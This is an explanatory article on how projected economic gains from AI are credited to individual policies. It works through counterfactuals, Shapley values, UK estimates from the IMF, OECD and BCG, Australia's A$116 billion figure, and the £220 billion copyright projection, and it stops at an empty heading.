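# Attributing projected AI economic gains to individual policy choices

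## What it means to credit a policy with an economic gain

Governments, consultancies and trade associations publish estimates of how much artificial intelligence (AI) will add to national economies, and these estimates now appear regularly in arguments about law. People who favour or oppose a rule assign part of the estimated total to that rule. This is attribution, the claim that a stated part of a gain or loss is due to one cause, here a policy.

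British copyright law is a current example. In research commissioned by Microsoft, the consultancy Public First projected that AI could add up to £510 billion to Britain's output in 2035 if companies could copy protected works for computer analysis without permission, and £290 billion if they needed licences. In that projection, up to £220 billion depends on the rule. An article on PoliticsHome presented that gap to ministers, who have not yet made a decision. In October 2026 the chair of the parliamentary committee on culture and media wrote, in the House of Commons letter *AI and copyright* (2026), that the government had not yet said what regulatory action it intended to take.

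The £220 billion figure is right only if several things are true. AI would have to add about £510 billion under the permissive rule, and the strict rule would have to slow companies down as much as Public First assumed. Everything else that affects AI's usefulness, such as electricity prices, skills and other countries' laws, would have to be the same under both rules. And no other part of the economy could make up for any of the lost output.

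### Measures of output

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of the final goods and services that an economy produces in a year. Gross value added (GVA) is the value of what a firm, industry or country produces, minus the cost of the goods and services used up in producing it. A bakery that sells £300,000 of bread and buys £100,000 of flour and electricity has a GVA of £200,000. GDP equals a country's total GVA plus taxes on products minus subsidies on them, so the two totals are close.

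GVA is useful because statisticians can split it by industry. The UK government's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an impact assessment (an official document setting out a proposed rule's expected costs and benefits), put the GVA of Britain's creative industries at £146 billion in 2024, nearly 6% of the national total.

Labour productivity is output per hour worked, or sometimes output per worker. Growth in multifactor productivity, also called total factor productivity, is the part of output growth that increases in labour and capital do not explain. If output grows by 3%, and extra hours and equipment account for 2 percentage points, multifactor productivity accounts for the remaining 1 point.

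The difference between labour productivity and multifactor productivity matters here because companies have to spend money to use AI. A law firm that buys software and computing may raise its output per hour, but economists credit part of that rise to the purchases. A projection of labour productivity will therefore often exceed a projection of multifactor productivity for the same technology, even when the two are consistent.

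### Projections, baselines and counterfactuals

Public First's figures for 2035 are projections, which estimate what would happen if stated assumptions held. Someone can make a projection without believing its assumptions will hold, whereas a forecast is a judgement about what will happen. Public First made one projection for each of several possible copyright rules, at most one of which can be in force in 2035.

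A baseline is the path of the economy against which someone measures a gain or loss. A counterfactual is what would have happened, or would happen, without the policy. The two differ in arguments about AI and law, though people often use the words interchangeably. The baseline for AI's total gain is an economy without the technology, whereas the counterfactual for a copyright rule is an economy that has the technology but a different copyright rule. The rule's marginal effect is the difference it makes when everything else is as it would otherwise be.

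The UK government's *Green Book* (2026), the Treasury's guidance on weighing up policies, requires officials to describe the counterfactual for every proposal, which it calls "business as usual". Officials have to allow for changes that would happen without the new policy, as companies and public bodies go on pursuing their aims. Outcomes that would have happened anyway are "deadweight", and only what the policy adds counts as "additionality". Exaggerating the costs and risks of business as usual will make almost any intervention look attractive.

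One policy can also have more than one plausible counterfactual, and its marginal effect depends on which is used. In the copyright impact assessment, officials compared each option with two. In the first, the licensing market is limited, and AI companies keep training their systems in more permissive countries and pay for few publicly available British works. In the second, the market expands as foreign court rulings, new policies abroad or better technical barriers lead the companies to pay for more. A broad exception to copyright costs British creators more in the second case, because they have more income to lose.

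### Three questions that people run together

A large figure attached to a law might answer any of these questions:

- How large is the total gain from AI?
- How much smaller would the gain be without the policy?
- What share of the total "belongs" to the policy?

To estimate the total gain from AI, an economist compares an economy that has AI with one that does not, and need not mention any particular law. A legislator faces the question of how much smaller the gain would be without a given policy, which requires comparing two economies that both have AI and differ only in that policy. A third question takes the total as given and asks what share of it each cause contributed. No statistic records which pound of output came from which law, so anyone who wants shares must first choose a rule for dividing the total.

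The £220 billion is the difference between two projections, so it measures how much smaller the gain would be in one than in the other. But Public First also described it as 43% of the gain that AI could bring, which makes it look like a share of that gain. An invented example shows what goes wrong when people read it that way.

### Two policies and one gain

Suppose a country is considering two policies. Policy A gives AI developers easier access to data, and Policy B pays to train employees to use AI tools well. Suppose too that economists know for certain how much AI would add to annual GDP with neither policy, with each one alone, and with both.

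| Policies in force | Gain in annual GDP from AI (£ billion) |
|---|---|
| Neither | 20 |
| A alone | 30 |
| B alone | 50 |
| Both | 100 |

The country adopts both policies, and a later government considers repealing one. Without A, the gain would fall from 100 to 50. Without B, it would fall from 100 to 30. Supporters of A can truthfully say that 50 of the gain depends on their policy, and supporters of B can truthfully say that 70 depends on theirs. These claims total 120, but AI's entire gain is only 100, and the two policies together add only 80 of that, since 20 would have arrived with neither.

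Both sides' arithmetic is correct. A alone adds 10 and B alone adds 30. Having both adds a further 40, because trained staff get more out of tools that have good data behind them. Repealing either policy would lose all of that 40, so both sides count it.

Officials wrote in the copyright impact assessment that a broad exception could in theory prompt a company to develop a leading general-purpose AI model in Britain, but only if other barriers, such as energy costs, were also removed. If such a model appeared, advocates of cheap electricity could claim credit for it as fairly as advocates of the exception.

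Policies can also overlap, in which case adding up the losses from repealing each one instead understates their combined effect. If A alone had brought the gain to 70 and B alone to 80, with 100 for both as before, repealing A would reduce the gain by 20 and repealing B would reduce it by 30. Those losses sum to 50, less than the 80 that the pair adds, because each policy would partly make up for the loss of the other.

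The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1951, is a standard method in game theory for dividing a joint gain into parts that add up to the total. It credits each policy with the amount it adds when the policies are introduced one at a time, averaged over every possible order. With two policies, each one's share is the average of what it adds when it comes first and what it adds when it comes second.

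| Order of adoption | A adds | B adds |
|---|---|---|
| A first, then B | 10 | 70 |
| B first, then A | 50 | 30 |
| Average | 30 | 50 |

A receives 30 and B receives 50, which makes 80, and the 20 that would have come anyway goes to neither.

There is a strong argument for averaging over orders, which is Shapley's method. He proved that only this method meets all four conditions that *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026), a paper on estimating such shares, lists for a fair division. The shares must sum to the whole joint gain (the "efficiency" condition). Two interchangeable participants must receive equal shares. A participant who adds nothing to any combination must receive nothing. The division must also be linear: if the gain is the sum of two parts, such as one in manufacturing and one in services, dividing each part and adding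 the results must give the same shares as dividing the whole.

So the Shapley value is a good way to divide the gain into shares, but a poor guide to the effect of repeal. Repealing A costs 50 if B is in force and 10 if it is not. A's share of 30 is the average of those two costs, so it is not the cost of repeal in either case.

*Explaining by Removing* (2020), a paper on explaining the outputs of machine-learning systems, a field that uses the same mathematics, contrasts the Shapley value with the simpler method of removing one participant and measuring the change. Removal relies on a single marginal contribution and so neglects interactions among participants. That is a fair objection if the aim is to divide credit, but a legislator who is considering repealing one law and keeping all the others wants to know exactly that contribution.

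A full Shapley calculation is also hard to carry out because it requires the gain under every combination of policies. Two policies make four combinations and ten make 1,024. A country experiences only one combination at a time, so economists have to model the rest.

The UK government's Green Book is stricter than the game theorists. When a group of projects aims at what the Treasury calls transformational change, a radical and permanent change in how something works, the group's value is often greater than the sum of its parts. The Treasury calls it "not meaningful to divide" that value among the individual projects. A division is always possible, as the 30 and 50 show, but the Treasury is right when it comes to decisions. An official who used the 30 to decide whether to keep policy A would be using a number that doesn't measure the result of any choice the government has.

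### Levels, growth rates and cumulative sums

Even a sound estimate of a policy's marginal effect can look large or small depending on how its author expresses it. For example, a policy might raise growth by 0.1 percentage points a year for ten years in an economy whose GDP would otherwise stay at £3,000 billion.

The effect can be stated as a growth rate, a level or a cumulative sum. It adds 0.1 percentage points a year to GDP growth. The level is the extra GDP in one chosen year, which is £3 billion in the first year and about £30 billion in the tenth. The cumulative sum is the extra GDP over all ten years, about £165 billion. A campaigner can accurately quote any of the three.

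A different policy might raise GDP by 1% in its first year and have no further effect on growth, leaving the economy £30 billion larger from then on. In the tenth year, both policies add about £30 billion to GDP, but over the decade this one adds £300 billion, nearly twice as much as the other. The gain in a single year is therefore not enough to work out the total, and neither figure shows whether growth will stay faster.

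The £220 billion is a level of loss for 2035 alone. It is not a total over the decade, and it does not include an estimate for earlier years such as 2028. Other estimates start from a growth rate and convert it to a level. The copyright impact assessment, for instance, quotes an estimate from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) that AI adoption could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points to Britain's productivity growth. Officials translated this into £55–140 billion of GVA in 2030 and called the estimates highly uncertain.

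Cumulative sums also depend on how they are adjusted and how many years they cover. The Treasury tells officials to remove the effect of inflation and to discount later years, because people generally prefer to have benefits sooner. At a discount rate of 3% a year, the £300 billion above shrinks to about £256 billion. The Treasury's standard period for regulations is ten years, and extending the same steady gain to twenty would double the undiscounted sum for the same policy.

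### Why one sector's gain is not the economy's gain

A policy that favours one industry usually draws workers into it, most of whom would otherwise have produced something elsewhere. Suppose a rule leads 10,000 people to move from jobs where each produces £60,000 a year to jobs at AI companies where each produces £80,000. The AI sector's GVA rises by £800 million, but the sectors they left lose £600 million, so the economy gains £200 million, a quarter of the gain the AI industry could report.

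British officials have to assume "full displacement of jobs", meaning that every job a proposal creates is filled by someone leaving another job. A department that wants to claim extra employment needs compelling evidence and its chief economist's approval. This working assumption will be too strict where many people are out of work, but it puts the burden of proof on those who claim new jobs. Ignoring displacement in effect means assuming that none of the new workers had jobs before.

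Investment can also be diverted from other uses. Investors who build a data centre may put less into warehouses or laboratories, in which case only part of the data centre investment adds to the total. Foreign investment is more likely to be additional. The Treasury therefore asks officials to consider whether public spending will "crowd out" private investment or "crowd in" more of it.

The effect on one sector can also be much smaller than the effect on the economy. Britain's AI companies contributed about £12 billion of GVA in 2024, but in most projections the larger gains come from banks, hospitals and factories that use AI, and those gains do not appear in the AI sector's accounts. Anyone who judged a rule only by its effect on AI developers would miss most of the benefit to their customers.

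Some of what looks like a gain is only a transfer of money. If a copyright exception lets a British developer stop paying a British publisher, the developer gains what the publisher loses, and the country saves only the cost of negotiating the licence. If the developer is American, Britain loses the income from the fee. Officials judged that most of the licensing revenue British creators lost under a broad exception would go to companies abroad.

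## How Britain and Australia arrived at their national totals

When the British government published its AI Opportunities Action Plan on 13 January 2025, ministers cited an International Monetary Fund estimate that AI could raise productivity by as much as 1.5 percentage points a year. They said these gains could be worth "up to an average £47bn" a year over a decade, as Computer Weekly reported in *UK government unveils AI-fuelled industrial strategy*. In the press release *Prime Minister sets out blueprint to turbocharge AI* (2025), the government also promised AI Growth Zones, where developers of AI infrastructure would get planning permission sooner. The £47 billion figure does not separate what AI would add with those policies from what it would add without them.

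### Where the 1.5 points came from

The estimate comes from a box by Marina Tavares in the IMF's *Slowdown in Global Medium-Term Growth* (2024), a chapter of its World Economic Outlook. Tavares modeled the British economy under two scenarios. In one, AI mainly helps people whose jobs it complements, such as managers and professionals, and output ends up almost 10% higher. In the other, AI also makes production more efficient across the economy, and output ends up 16% higher.

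Tavares then put Britain's productivity gain at 0.9% to 1.5% a year. Those rates match the two output gains spread over ten years, since an extra 1.5% of growth a year for a decade makes an economy 16% larger. The top rate therefore belongs to the more generous scenario and includes the effect of a lot of extra investment. Multifactor productivity rises by almost 4% in that scenario, or about 0.4% a year. Spreading the whole 16% over ten years also slightly overstates the annual rate, because Tavares expected most, but not all, of the gain in the first decade.

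Tavares attributed Britain's high rate to its "robust digital infrastructure, skilled labor force, innovation ecosystem, and regulatory framework". She was comparing Britain with emerging economies, many of which could expect less than half the gain. So British regulation as it stood in 2024 was one of her reasons for expecting a large gain. In her two scenarios, she varied what AI can do but not how strict the rules are.

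The IMF did not build a gain of this size into its forecast. Its *United Kingdom 2024 Article IV Consultation* (2024), published three months later, projected total British growth of 1.5% in 2025 and 1.7% in 2026. It listed AI adoption as an upside risk, meaning something that could make growth faster than forecast.

### What £47 billion a year adds up to

The £47 billion is 1.5% of £3.13 trillion, which is roughly what Britain's GDP would average over a decade of ordinary growth. It is the amount AI would add to annual output in one year at the IMF's top rate. Because each year's gain lasts, output would be £94 billion higher in the second year and £470 billion higher by the tenth. The extra output over the decade would total about £2.6 trillion.

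The growth rate and the sum of money that ministers gave do not describe the same gain. Readers told that AI is worth an average of £47 billion a year over a decade would probably expect a total of £470 billion, which is less than a fifth of what the growth rate implies. For the extra output to average £47 billion, it would have to rise by only about £8.5 billion each year, which is 0.27 percentage points of growth.

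An extra £470 billion would be about 15% of GDP. In *Unlocking AI-Led Productivity Growth in the United Kingdom*, IMF economists Bellon, Deb and colleagues (2026) later projected a gain about half as large, with AI raising British output by about 8% in ten years and multifactor productivity by 1.4%. They warned that some of the investment behind the 8% could go to foreign providers of AI services, leaving less of the gain in Britain.

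### The switch to the OECD's range

UK officials now use the OECD's range of 0.4 to 1.3 points a year, the source of the £55–140 billion for 2030 that they quoted in the copyright impact assessment. The UK government's *AI Skills Boost* (2026), a document about a training programme, explains how they convert this range into GVA. The conversion starts with three scenarios for the share of companies that use AI intensively, which rises from 5% in 2024 to 30%, 47% or 60% in 2034.

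In the middle scenario, AI adds 0.97 points a year to labour productivity growth, which compounds to 10.1% over ten years. Officials assumed that the gain grows in proportion to adoption. On their curve, adoption reaches 19.2% in 2030, which is 40.8% of the way from zero to 47%. They therefore took 40.8% of the 10.1%, or 4.1%, and multiplied it by a projected GVA of £2,840 billion to get £117 billion. The slow and fast scenarios give the £55 billion and £140 billion figures.

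Counting AI adoption from zero raises the result. The formula gives a gain of about £28 billion from AI in 2024, before any of the projected growth in adoption. If officials had counted only adoption above the initial 5%, the middle estimate for 2030 would be about £97 billion and the range roughly £44–120 billion.

A UK government press release about the training programme gave only the top of the range, "up to £140 billion in annual economic output". This is a smaller claim than the £47 billion of a year earlier, though the figure is about three times as large. If GDP rose by a further £47 billion each year from 2025, it would be £282 billion higher by 2030, twice the new upper figure.

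Other published estimates don't fit either version. The UK government's *Executive summary with introduction and next steps* (2025), part of a study of AI skills, quotes £400 billion by 2030 from a Public First report on Google's impact in Britain. That is nearly three times the top of the OECD-based range for the same year. The Tony Blair Institute's *The Impact of AI on the Labour Market* is much more cautious about the near term. It projects that AI will raise GDP by 0.1% to 1% over five years and by 5% to 14% by 2050, whereas the official range for 2030 is about 2% to 5%.

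The consultancy BCG produced the largest-sounding number. It projected that broad use of off-the-shelf AI tools could add a cumulative total of about £400 billion to British GDP over a decade, and that deeper use in the most exposed industries could bring this to around £1 trillion. BCG's *AI Productivity Model Methodology Note* equates these sums with 0.3 to 0.8 points a year of labour productivity growth, and states that the model is not a GDP forecast. A gain of 0.8 points a year would leave annual output about 8% higher after ten years, or roughly £200 billion in today's economy. BCG's £1 trillion is well under half of the £2.6 trillion that the government's "average £47bn" implies.

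The estimates are easier to compare as the percentage by which each would raise annual output, or labour productivity, after ten years.

| Estimate for Britain | Headline | Gain after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| IMF (2024), top rate, as ministers used it | Average of £47 billion a year | About 15% |
| OECD range, as officials converted it | £55–140 billion in 2030 | 4.0–13.5% |
| BCG | £400 billion to £1 trillion over a decade | About 3–8% |
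| Bellon and colleagues (2026) | 8% of output | About 8% |

### How the task-based model works

All of these economists used some form of task-based model, which adds up AI's savings on individual work tasks to estimate the gain for the whole economy. The Penn Wharton Budget Model's projection for the United States uses the same approach. The OECD and BCG adapted the version that MIT economist Daron Acemoglu set out in *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025). That version relies on Hulten's theorem, which holds that when a task gets cheaper, the economy's productivity rises by the task's share of GDP multiplied by the cost saving. For example, if bookkeeping makes up 2% of the economy and AI cuts its cost by 10%, productivity rises by 0.2%.

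Economists multiply four numbers, which *AI Economics* (2026) lists as the scope of the tasks, feasibility, labour's share and the gain per task.

The scope is the share of tasks exposed to AI. Researchers go through O*NET, a US government database of occupations, and judge for each task whether AI could help someone do it much faster. *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies* (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, OECD, 2025) found that 50% to 80% of tasks are exposed in industries such as finance and IT services, but only about 10% to 30% in farming, mining and construction. The five most exposed industries make up about 23% of the British economy and about 15% of Japan's, Italy's or Germany's. This is one reason the OECD projects a larger gain for Britain.

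Feasibility is the share of the exposed tasks in which companies actually use AI. Filippucci and colleagues approximated it with the share of firms that use AI in their core business. They had no comparable survey for Britain, so they estimated current adoption from the country's digital infrastructure, skills and mix of industries. The 5% that officials start from is therefore a modelled estimate. In the economists' three scenarios for the next ten years, none of which depends on a particular law, AI spreads as fast as electricity (slow), computers and the internet (medium) or mobile phones (fast).

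The gain per task comes from experiments, which have found improvements ranging from about 14% in customer service to 56% in coding. Filippucci and colleagues averaged the three most precise results to get 30%.

Companies pay for offices, computers and machinery as well as labour. If AI saves only labour, a 27% saving on wages is a smaller saving on total costs, so Acemoglu multiplied the wage saving by labour's share of total costs. Filippucci and colleagues did not, reasoning that an employee who finishes a task sooner also frees the office space and computer used for it, so the saving applies to all costs.

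Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2024), in *Miracle or Myth*, allowed for two ways in which industries affect one another. One adds to the overall gain, because cheaper services from one industry, such as accountancy, reduce costs for others, such as manufacturing. The other, the Baumol effect, reduces it. As some industries become much more productive, their prices fall, but people may not buy much more from them. Spending and workers then shift towards industries that improve slowly, such as social care. BCG's analysts held the weight of each industry constant, so their figures leave out the Baumol effect.

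The result so far is a gain in multifactor productivity. To convert it into a gain in labour productivity, economists usually divide by labour's share of income, because more productive firms also invest more. If that share is two-thirds, a 2% gain becomes 3%.

### From Acemoglu's 0.7% to the OECD's range

Acemoglu counted 19.9% of tasks, weighted by wages, as exposed to AI, and assumed that companies would find it worthwhile to use AI for 23% of those within ten years, or 4.6% of all tasks. He assumed AI would cut labour costs on those tasks by 27%, which would cut their total costs by 14.4% if labour's share is 53.5%. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives a rise in multifactor productivity of 0.66% over ten years, or less than 0.07% a year.

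In an earlier draft the result was 0.71%, which is what the same sum gives with a labour share of 57%. *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, stressed that this was the total for the whole decade and called 0.71 points a year, ten times as much, a plausible estimate. Acemoglu argued that AI would struggle with many of the remaining tasks, where success depends on context and is hard to measure, and reduced his estimate to less than 0.55%.

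The table below changes his inputs one at a time until the results match the low and high ends of the OECD's range for Britain. The exposure figures of 30% and 50% are round numbers chosen to fit, because Filippucci and colleagues worked industry by industry.

| Change to the calculation | Towards the slow scenario | Towards the fast scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's inputs | 0.66% | 0.66% |
| Saving per task rises from 27% to 30% | 0.73% | 0.73% |
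| Saving applies to all costs, not only labour | 1.37% | 1.37% |
| Exposure rises from 19.9% to 30% or 50% | 2.07% | 3.45% |
| Adoption rises from 23% to 30% or 60% | 2.70% | 9.00% |
| Multifactor productivity becomes labour productivity | 4.05% | 13.50% |

The saving per task, the input that experiments measure most directly, makes little difference. Two accounting choices, whether AI saves capital as well as labour and which kind of productivity to report, together multiply the result by about 2.8. That accounts for more than half of the sixfold gap between Acemoglu's estimate and the OECD's slow scenario. The rest of that gap, and most of the twentyfold gap at the fast end, comes from judgements about exposure and adoption over the next ten years.

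### Inputs that 2026 has overtaken

Several of these numbers are based on AI as it was in 2023. The exposure ratings assume that year's language models, in some scenarios with extra software built on top, and British officials state that their range assumes no significant improvement in AI's capabilities. By late 2026, AI agents were completing programming jobs that take a skilled person a full working day. Anyone rating the same tasks again would mark more of them as exposed, so Acemoglu's 19.9% is now too low.

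Acemoglu's 23% is also out of date. It comes from a study of computer vision that estimated the share of tasks in which replacing workers would be cost-effective at the prices of the time. Bellon and colleagues cite evidence that the cost of using AI models has been falling by roughly 90% a year. If exposure is 50% and companies use AI in 30% of exposed tasks, Acemoglu's formula gives a gain of about 2.2%, more than three times his result.

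Adoption is harder to interpret. By mid-2025, about 34% of British businesses used AI in some way, nearly twice the 2023 share and already above the 30% that the OECD's slow scenario reaches in 2034. But that measure includes firms where staff only occasionally use a chatbot. BCG's analysts preferred a narrower measure, the share of firms that reported processing data with machine learning, which was 8% in early 2026. The officials' curves put intensive adoption in 2026 at 7% to 8% in all three scenarios, so the data cannot yet show which scenario Britain is following.

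The saving per task may be too low, since the experiments tested early tools. It could also be too high, because these models count every hour saved as an hour of extra output, which BCG's analysts describe as a standard assumption. They also used the upper limit whenever a single source gave a range of results, although they describe their estimates as conservative. Bellon and colleagues say current estimates could prove too low because models that add up savings on existing tasks leave out new products and faster research.

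### Where a law would enter the calculation

A law can change the total only by changing one of the inputs, usually adoption, although a law that forbids AI for certain tasks would reduce exposure. Estimating what a rule would cost the economy therefore usually means estimating how much adoption it would prevent. In the officials' middle scenario, reducing adoption in 2034 from 47% to 42% would cut the gain from 10.1% to 9.0%, a difference of about £30 billion in an economy of the size they project for 2030. The five-point reduction is a guess, and doubling it would double the loss.

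Officials took this approach to their own training programme. They assumed that training would raise each worker's output by 1% and multiplied that by 10 million workers and an average GVA of about £77,000, which gave more than £7.5 billion a year. They described the figure as highly uncertain.

Bellon and colleagues used a more elaborate method to estimate the cost of regulation. They assumed that regulatory uncertainty holds back 20% of potential AI adoption in Britain, and modelled a reform that removes half of that constraint. The other half represents safety and accountability requirements that they thought should stay. In their model, output after ten years would be 1.72 percentage points higher than in the baseline, worth about £50 billion a year.

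The 20% comes from a survey by the accountancy firm PwC, in which just over a fifth of executives worldwide said that compliance requirements greatly limited their organisation's use of AI. That figure doesn't measure how much adoption the requirements prevent, and the executives were describing compliance in many countries. To divide the 20% among occupations, the economists used ratings of how much responsibility a job carries and how serious a mistake would be. Hospitals would be careful about using AI in jobs with high ratings even if no regulator required it, so the ratings cannot separate the effect of the law from ordinary caution.

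Other evidence suggests that different factors matter more. When the same economists compared AI adoption across 30 countries, skills, digital infrastructure and openness to trade accounted for about three-quarters of the variation, though the comparison had no measure of regulation. The UK government's *Interim government response to the AI Champions' AI Adoption Plans* (2026) reported that 71% of firms named a lack of identified uses as a barrier and 60% named a lack of skills. However, nearly 60% of responses to an official call for evidence on technology adoption mentioned policy and regulatory uncertainty.

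The 1.72 points also depend on other policies, because Bellon and colleagues assumed that Britain had already solved its problems with planning, energy costs and finance for growing companies. In a separate scenario, expanding AI skills adds 1.58 points by the tenth year. The paper describes the regulatory and skills reforms as complementary and projects that together they could raise the output gain by two-thirds. Their separate effects add up to only 41% of the baseline gain in year ten, though 63% in year five. If the two-thirds refers to year ten, about 2 points of output depend on having both reforms and cannot be attributed to either alone. Access to foreign AI could matter more than either reform. A 25% rise in its cost would cut the five-year gain from 3.26% to 0.54%, a loss more than twice what the regulatory reform adds by then.

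### Australia's A$116 billion

Australia's Productivity Commission, an independent agency that advises the federal government, published its figure of A$116 billion in August 2025 in the interim report *Harnessing data and digital technology*. It drew on studies that estimated AI's effect on multifactor productivity over a decade at between 0.5% and 13%. The commission judged that a gain above 2.3% was likely, but acknowledged considerable uncertainty. It translated 2.3% into a rise of about 4.3% in labour productivity, and used that rise to calculate the A$116 billion.

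The conversion described above, with a labour share of about 53%, turns 2.3% into 4.3%. The A$116 billion is 4.3% of A$2.7 trillion, which was roughly Australia's annual GDP, so it is best understood as extra output in a single year, once the whole gain has arrived. The commission described it as an addition over the next decade, which many readers would take to mean a cumulative sum.

The choice of 2.3% affects the total more than any other step. With the same conversion, the lowest study's estimate would have given about A$25 billion and the highest about A$660 billion. The commission cautiously chose a figure near the bottom of the range and presented it as a minimum. But the choice depended on a judgement about which studies to trust, so the A$116 billion is no more certain than that judgement.

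In the report that included this total, the commission also advised the government to pause its plans for mandatory AI guardrails. The government had proposed ten guardrails in September 2024 for AI in high-risk settings, including requirements for risk management, testing, human oversight and record-keeping. The commission argued that existing laws, such as those on consumer protection and privacy, already cover many of the harms. It wanted the government to finish reviewing those laws for gaps first, fill any gaps with rules that apply to all technologies where possible, and regulate AI specifically only as a last resort. It also warned that economy-wide rules aimed at AI could limit growth.

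The commission did not estimate what the guardrails would cost or how much of the A$116 billion they would put at risk. Neither figure can be worked out from its total, which rests on studies of AI's overall effect and not on a comparison of Australia with and without the guardrails. The loss would have been A$11.6 billion a year if the guardrails had reduced the gain by a tenth and A$1.2 billion if they had reduced it by a hundredth, and the report gives no basis for choosing between these figures. The argument for a pause therefore has to rest on the commission's legal reasoning, which is reasonable on its own terms and does not depend on the size of AI's gains. If existing law already deals with a harm, a second set of rules adds compliance costs and little protection.

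Critics disputed that existing law is enough. Ed Husic, who had proposed the guardrails as industry minister and had since left the cabinet, argued for a single AI law instead of piecemeal changes to many laws. Australia's human rights commissioner, Lorraine Finlay, warned that the pursuit of productivity could entrench discrimination, and her commission also supported an AI law. Bellon and colleagues argue that well-designed rules on privacy, security and accountability can make companies more confident about investing in AI by reducing uncertainty about legal liability. If so, some guardrails could increase adoption, and a pause could reduce the gain.

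In its National AI Plan, published on 2 December 2025, the government chose to rely on existing laws and regulators and to set up an AI Safety Institute. It did not go ahead with the mandatory guardrails. The Productivity Commission's final report, published later that month, again treated AI-specific regulation as a last resort. Because the guardrails never took effect, nobody can measure what they would have cost.

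## Britain's copyright exception for AI training

The Australian government dropped its guardrails without any estimate of what they would have cost. In Britain's debate over copyright and AI, consultants working for technology companies have published several estimates. The British government spent more than a year consulting and cited those estimates, but published none of its own.

### The four options

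Training an AI model involves copying, because the developer must first collect and store text, images or code. In Britain, anyone who copies a protected work needs the owner's permission unless an exception applies. Since 2014, Britain has had an exception for text and data mining (TDM), the use of software to find patterns in large amounts of material. It covers only non-commercial research on works the researcher already has lawful access to. A company therefore usually needs licences to train a commercial model in Britain on copyrighted works.

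Copyright law applies country by country, so the company can train in the United States instead. Developers there argue that the "fair use" doctrine allows unlicensed training. The company can then sell the finished model in Britain. In 2025 the High Court ruled on the status of such imported models in Getty Images v Stability AI, and an appeal was pending in March 2026.

In December 2024 the government asked for views on four options:

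- **Option 0:** do nothing, and keep the non-commercial exception.
- **Option 1:** require licences in all cases, add transparency duties, and make models trained abroad comply with British copyright law before anyone can offer them in Britain.
- **Option 2:** introduce a broad exception for any purpose, which copyright owners could not refuse.
- **Option 3:** introduce an exception for any purpose with an opt-out, so that owners could withdraw their works, and add transparency duties. The EU has a similar rule.

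The government preferred Option 3 at the time. In the *Summary assessment of options* prepared for the consultation, Intellectual Property Office (IPO) officials rated its overall effect on welfare as positive. They could not put a value on any cost or benefit, and explained that a 2021 consultation had produced almost no quantitative evidence. The closest they came was to say that setting up the opt-out could cost businesses millions of pounds in total.

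### What Public First assumed

Public First modelled four scenarios that overlap with the government's options but do not match them exactly. It used a task-based model and mainly varied how soon new AI models reach British companies and how much data those companies can mine for commercial purposes.

| Scenario | New AI models reach Britain | Data for commercial mining |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Broad exception, no opt-out | As soon as in the US | The most of any scenario |
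| 2. Exception with an opt-out under an industry code | As soon as in the US | Significant, with some gaps |
| 3. Exception with a legal opt-out and transparency duties | As soon as in the EU | Limited by opt-outs |
| 4. Licences for all copyrighted content | Later than in the EU | Almost none without a licence |

The projections are £510 billion for Scenario 1 and £290 billion for Scenario 4, a difference of £220 billion. The projection for Scenario 3 is £60 billion lower than for Scenario 1. For Scenario 4, Public First also assumed that everyday AI tools would work less well in Britain. Copyright owners would have stronger grounds to object when a chatbot reads a web page to answer a question, and companies might stop uploading documents for analysis because they were unsure of the law.

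These assumptions about everyday tools must account for most of the £220 billion. Britain's AI sector could not lose that much, since it is worth £12 billion and its frontier model developers contributed only about £2 billion of that, so the loss has to come from companies that use AI. This fits the sector figures, in which AI's contribution falls from £49 billion to £26 billion in finance and from £56 billion to £30 billion in professional, scientific and technical activities.

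Public First's summary, *Why text and data mining matters for Britain’s businesses*, describes that last £26 billion figure as a possible loss in "life sciences alone". But it is for an industry category that also includes lawyers, accountants and advertising agencies. The full report gives a loss of £4.4 billion for life sciences occupations.

### Which scenario is current law?

Public First did not label any scenario as current law. The legal rule in Scenario 4 closely resembles it, since commercial mining would be lawful only with permission or under some narrow exception, but the economic effects differ. Under current law, British companies can buy models that developers trained in America without British licences. Officials treated late or withdrawn models as a risk of Option 1, which would extend British copyright law to models trained abroad, rather than as a consequence of doing nothing.

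If Scenario 4 is the status quo, £220 billion is what Britain would gain by adopting a broad exception. If Scenario 4 is closer to Option 1, £220 billion is the difference between two possible reforms, one very permissive and one very strict. Britain would then gain less by moving from today's law to a broad exception, and Public First published no projection from which to calculate that gain.

The second reading is more plausible. British companies can already use foreign models under current law, so in that respect Britain resembles Scenarios 1 and 2. But it lacks legal certainty for companies that want to train or fine-tune models or mine data in Britain themselves. An exception would help those companies, and ministers need to know how much they would gain, because that gain is the exception's marginal effect.

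### Which inputs did anyone measure?

Public First collected new data by surveying more than 1,000 businesses, including a general sample of 526. In the general sample, 47% said they did text and data mining, but only 19% used specialised tools for it, and the firm cautiously reported the lower figure. Of those users, 74% called external data essential, and 39% cited legal risks as a barrier to further AI adoption. The question about legal risks did not separate copyright from other law, such as data protection.

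The firm was less careful when it converted the 19% into "over 1 million" businesses. That total requires applying the 19% to all of Britain's roughly 5.5 million businesses, but the survey covered only those with employees, of which there are about 1.4 million. The sample also had roughly equal numbers of micro, small, medium and large companies, whereas about four-fifths of employers are micro businesses. Use was 13% among small companies, 26% among medium ones and 35% among large ones, so an average of 19% across four equal groups implies a rate of only about 2% among micro businesses. The national total would then be well under 100,000. If the firm had instead weighted its results to match the real population, the rate among micro businesses would have to be about a fifth, which conflicts with its own finding that use rises with size.

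These survey results measure how companies use data today, not how late an AI model would arrive under a licensing rule or how much worse it would be. Public First assumed how the law would change companies' use of data, in what it described as "stylised scenarios" with assumptions about legal uncertainty, regulatory friction and delayed releases. It also used judgement to classify tasks by how much they depend on fine-tuning and outside data.

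The £510 billion projection is high, at more than three times the top of the official OECD-based range for 2030, although it is for 2035. If the total were smaller, a 43% loss would be far smaller in pounds. The report gives a second loss figure, a quarter of the potential benefit, but doesn't explain which scenarios it compares.

Public First left out licence income, which it expected to rise gradually from Scenario 1 to Scenario 4 but judged unlikely to make up for the loss. That judgement is right if the loss is anywhere near £220 billion, since the global market for AI training data was worth about £2.2 billion in 2024, according to a figure the UK government cites. But if an exception would add only a few billion pounds a year, lost licence income and weaker incentives to create new works could cancel much of the gain.

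### One year of investment

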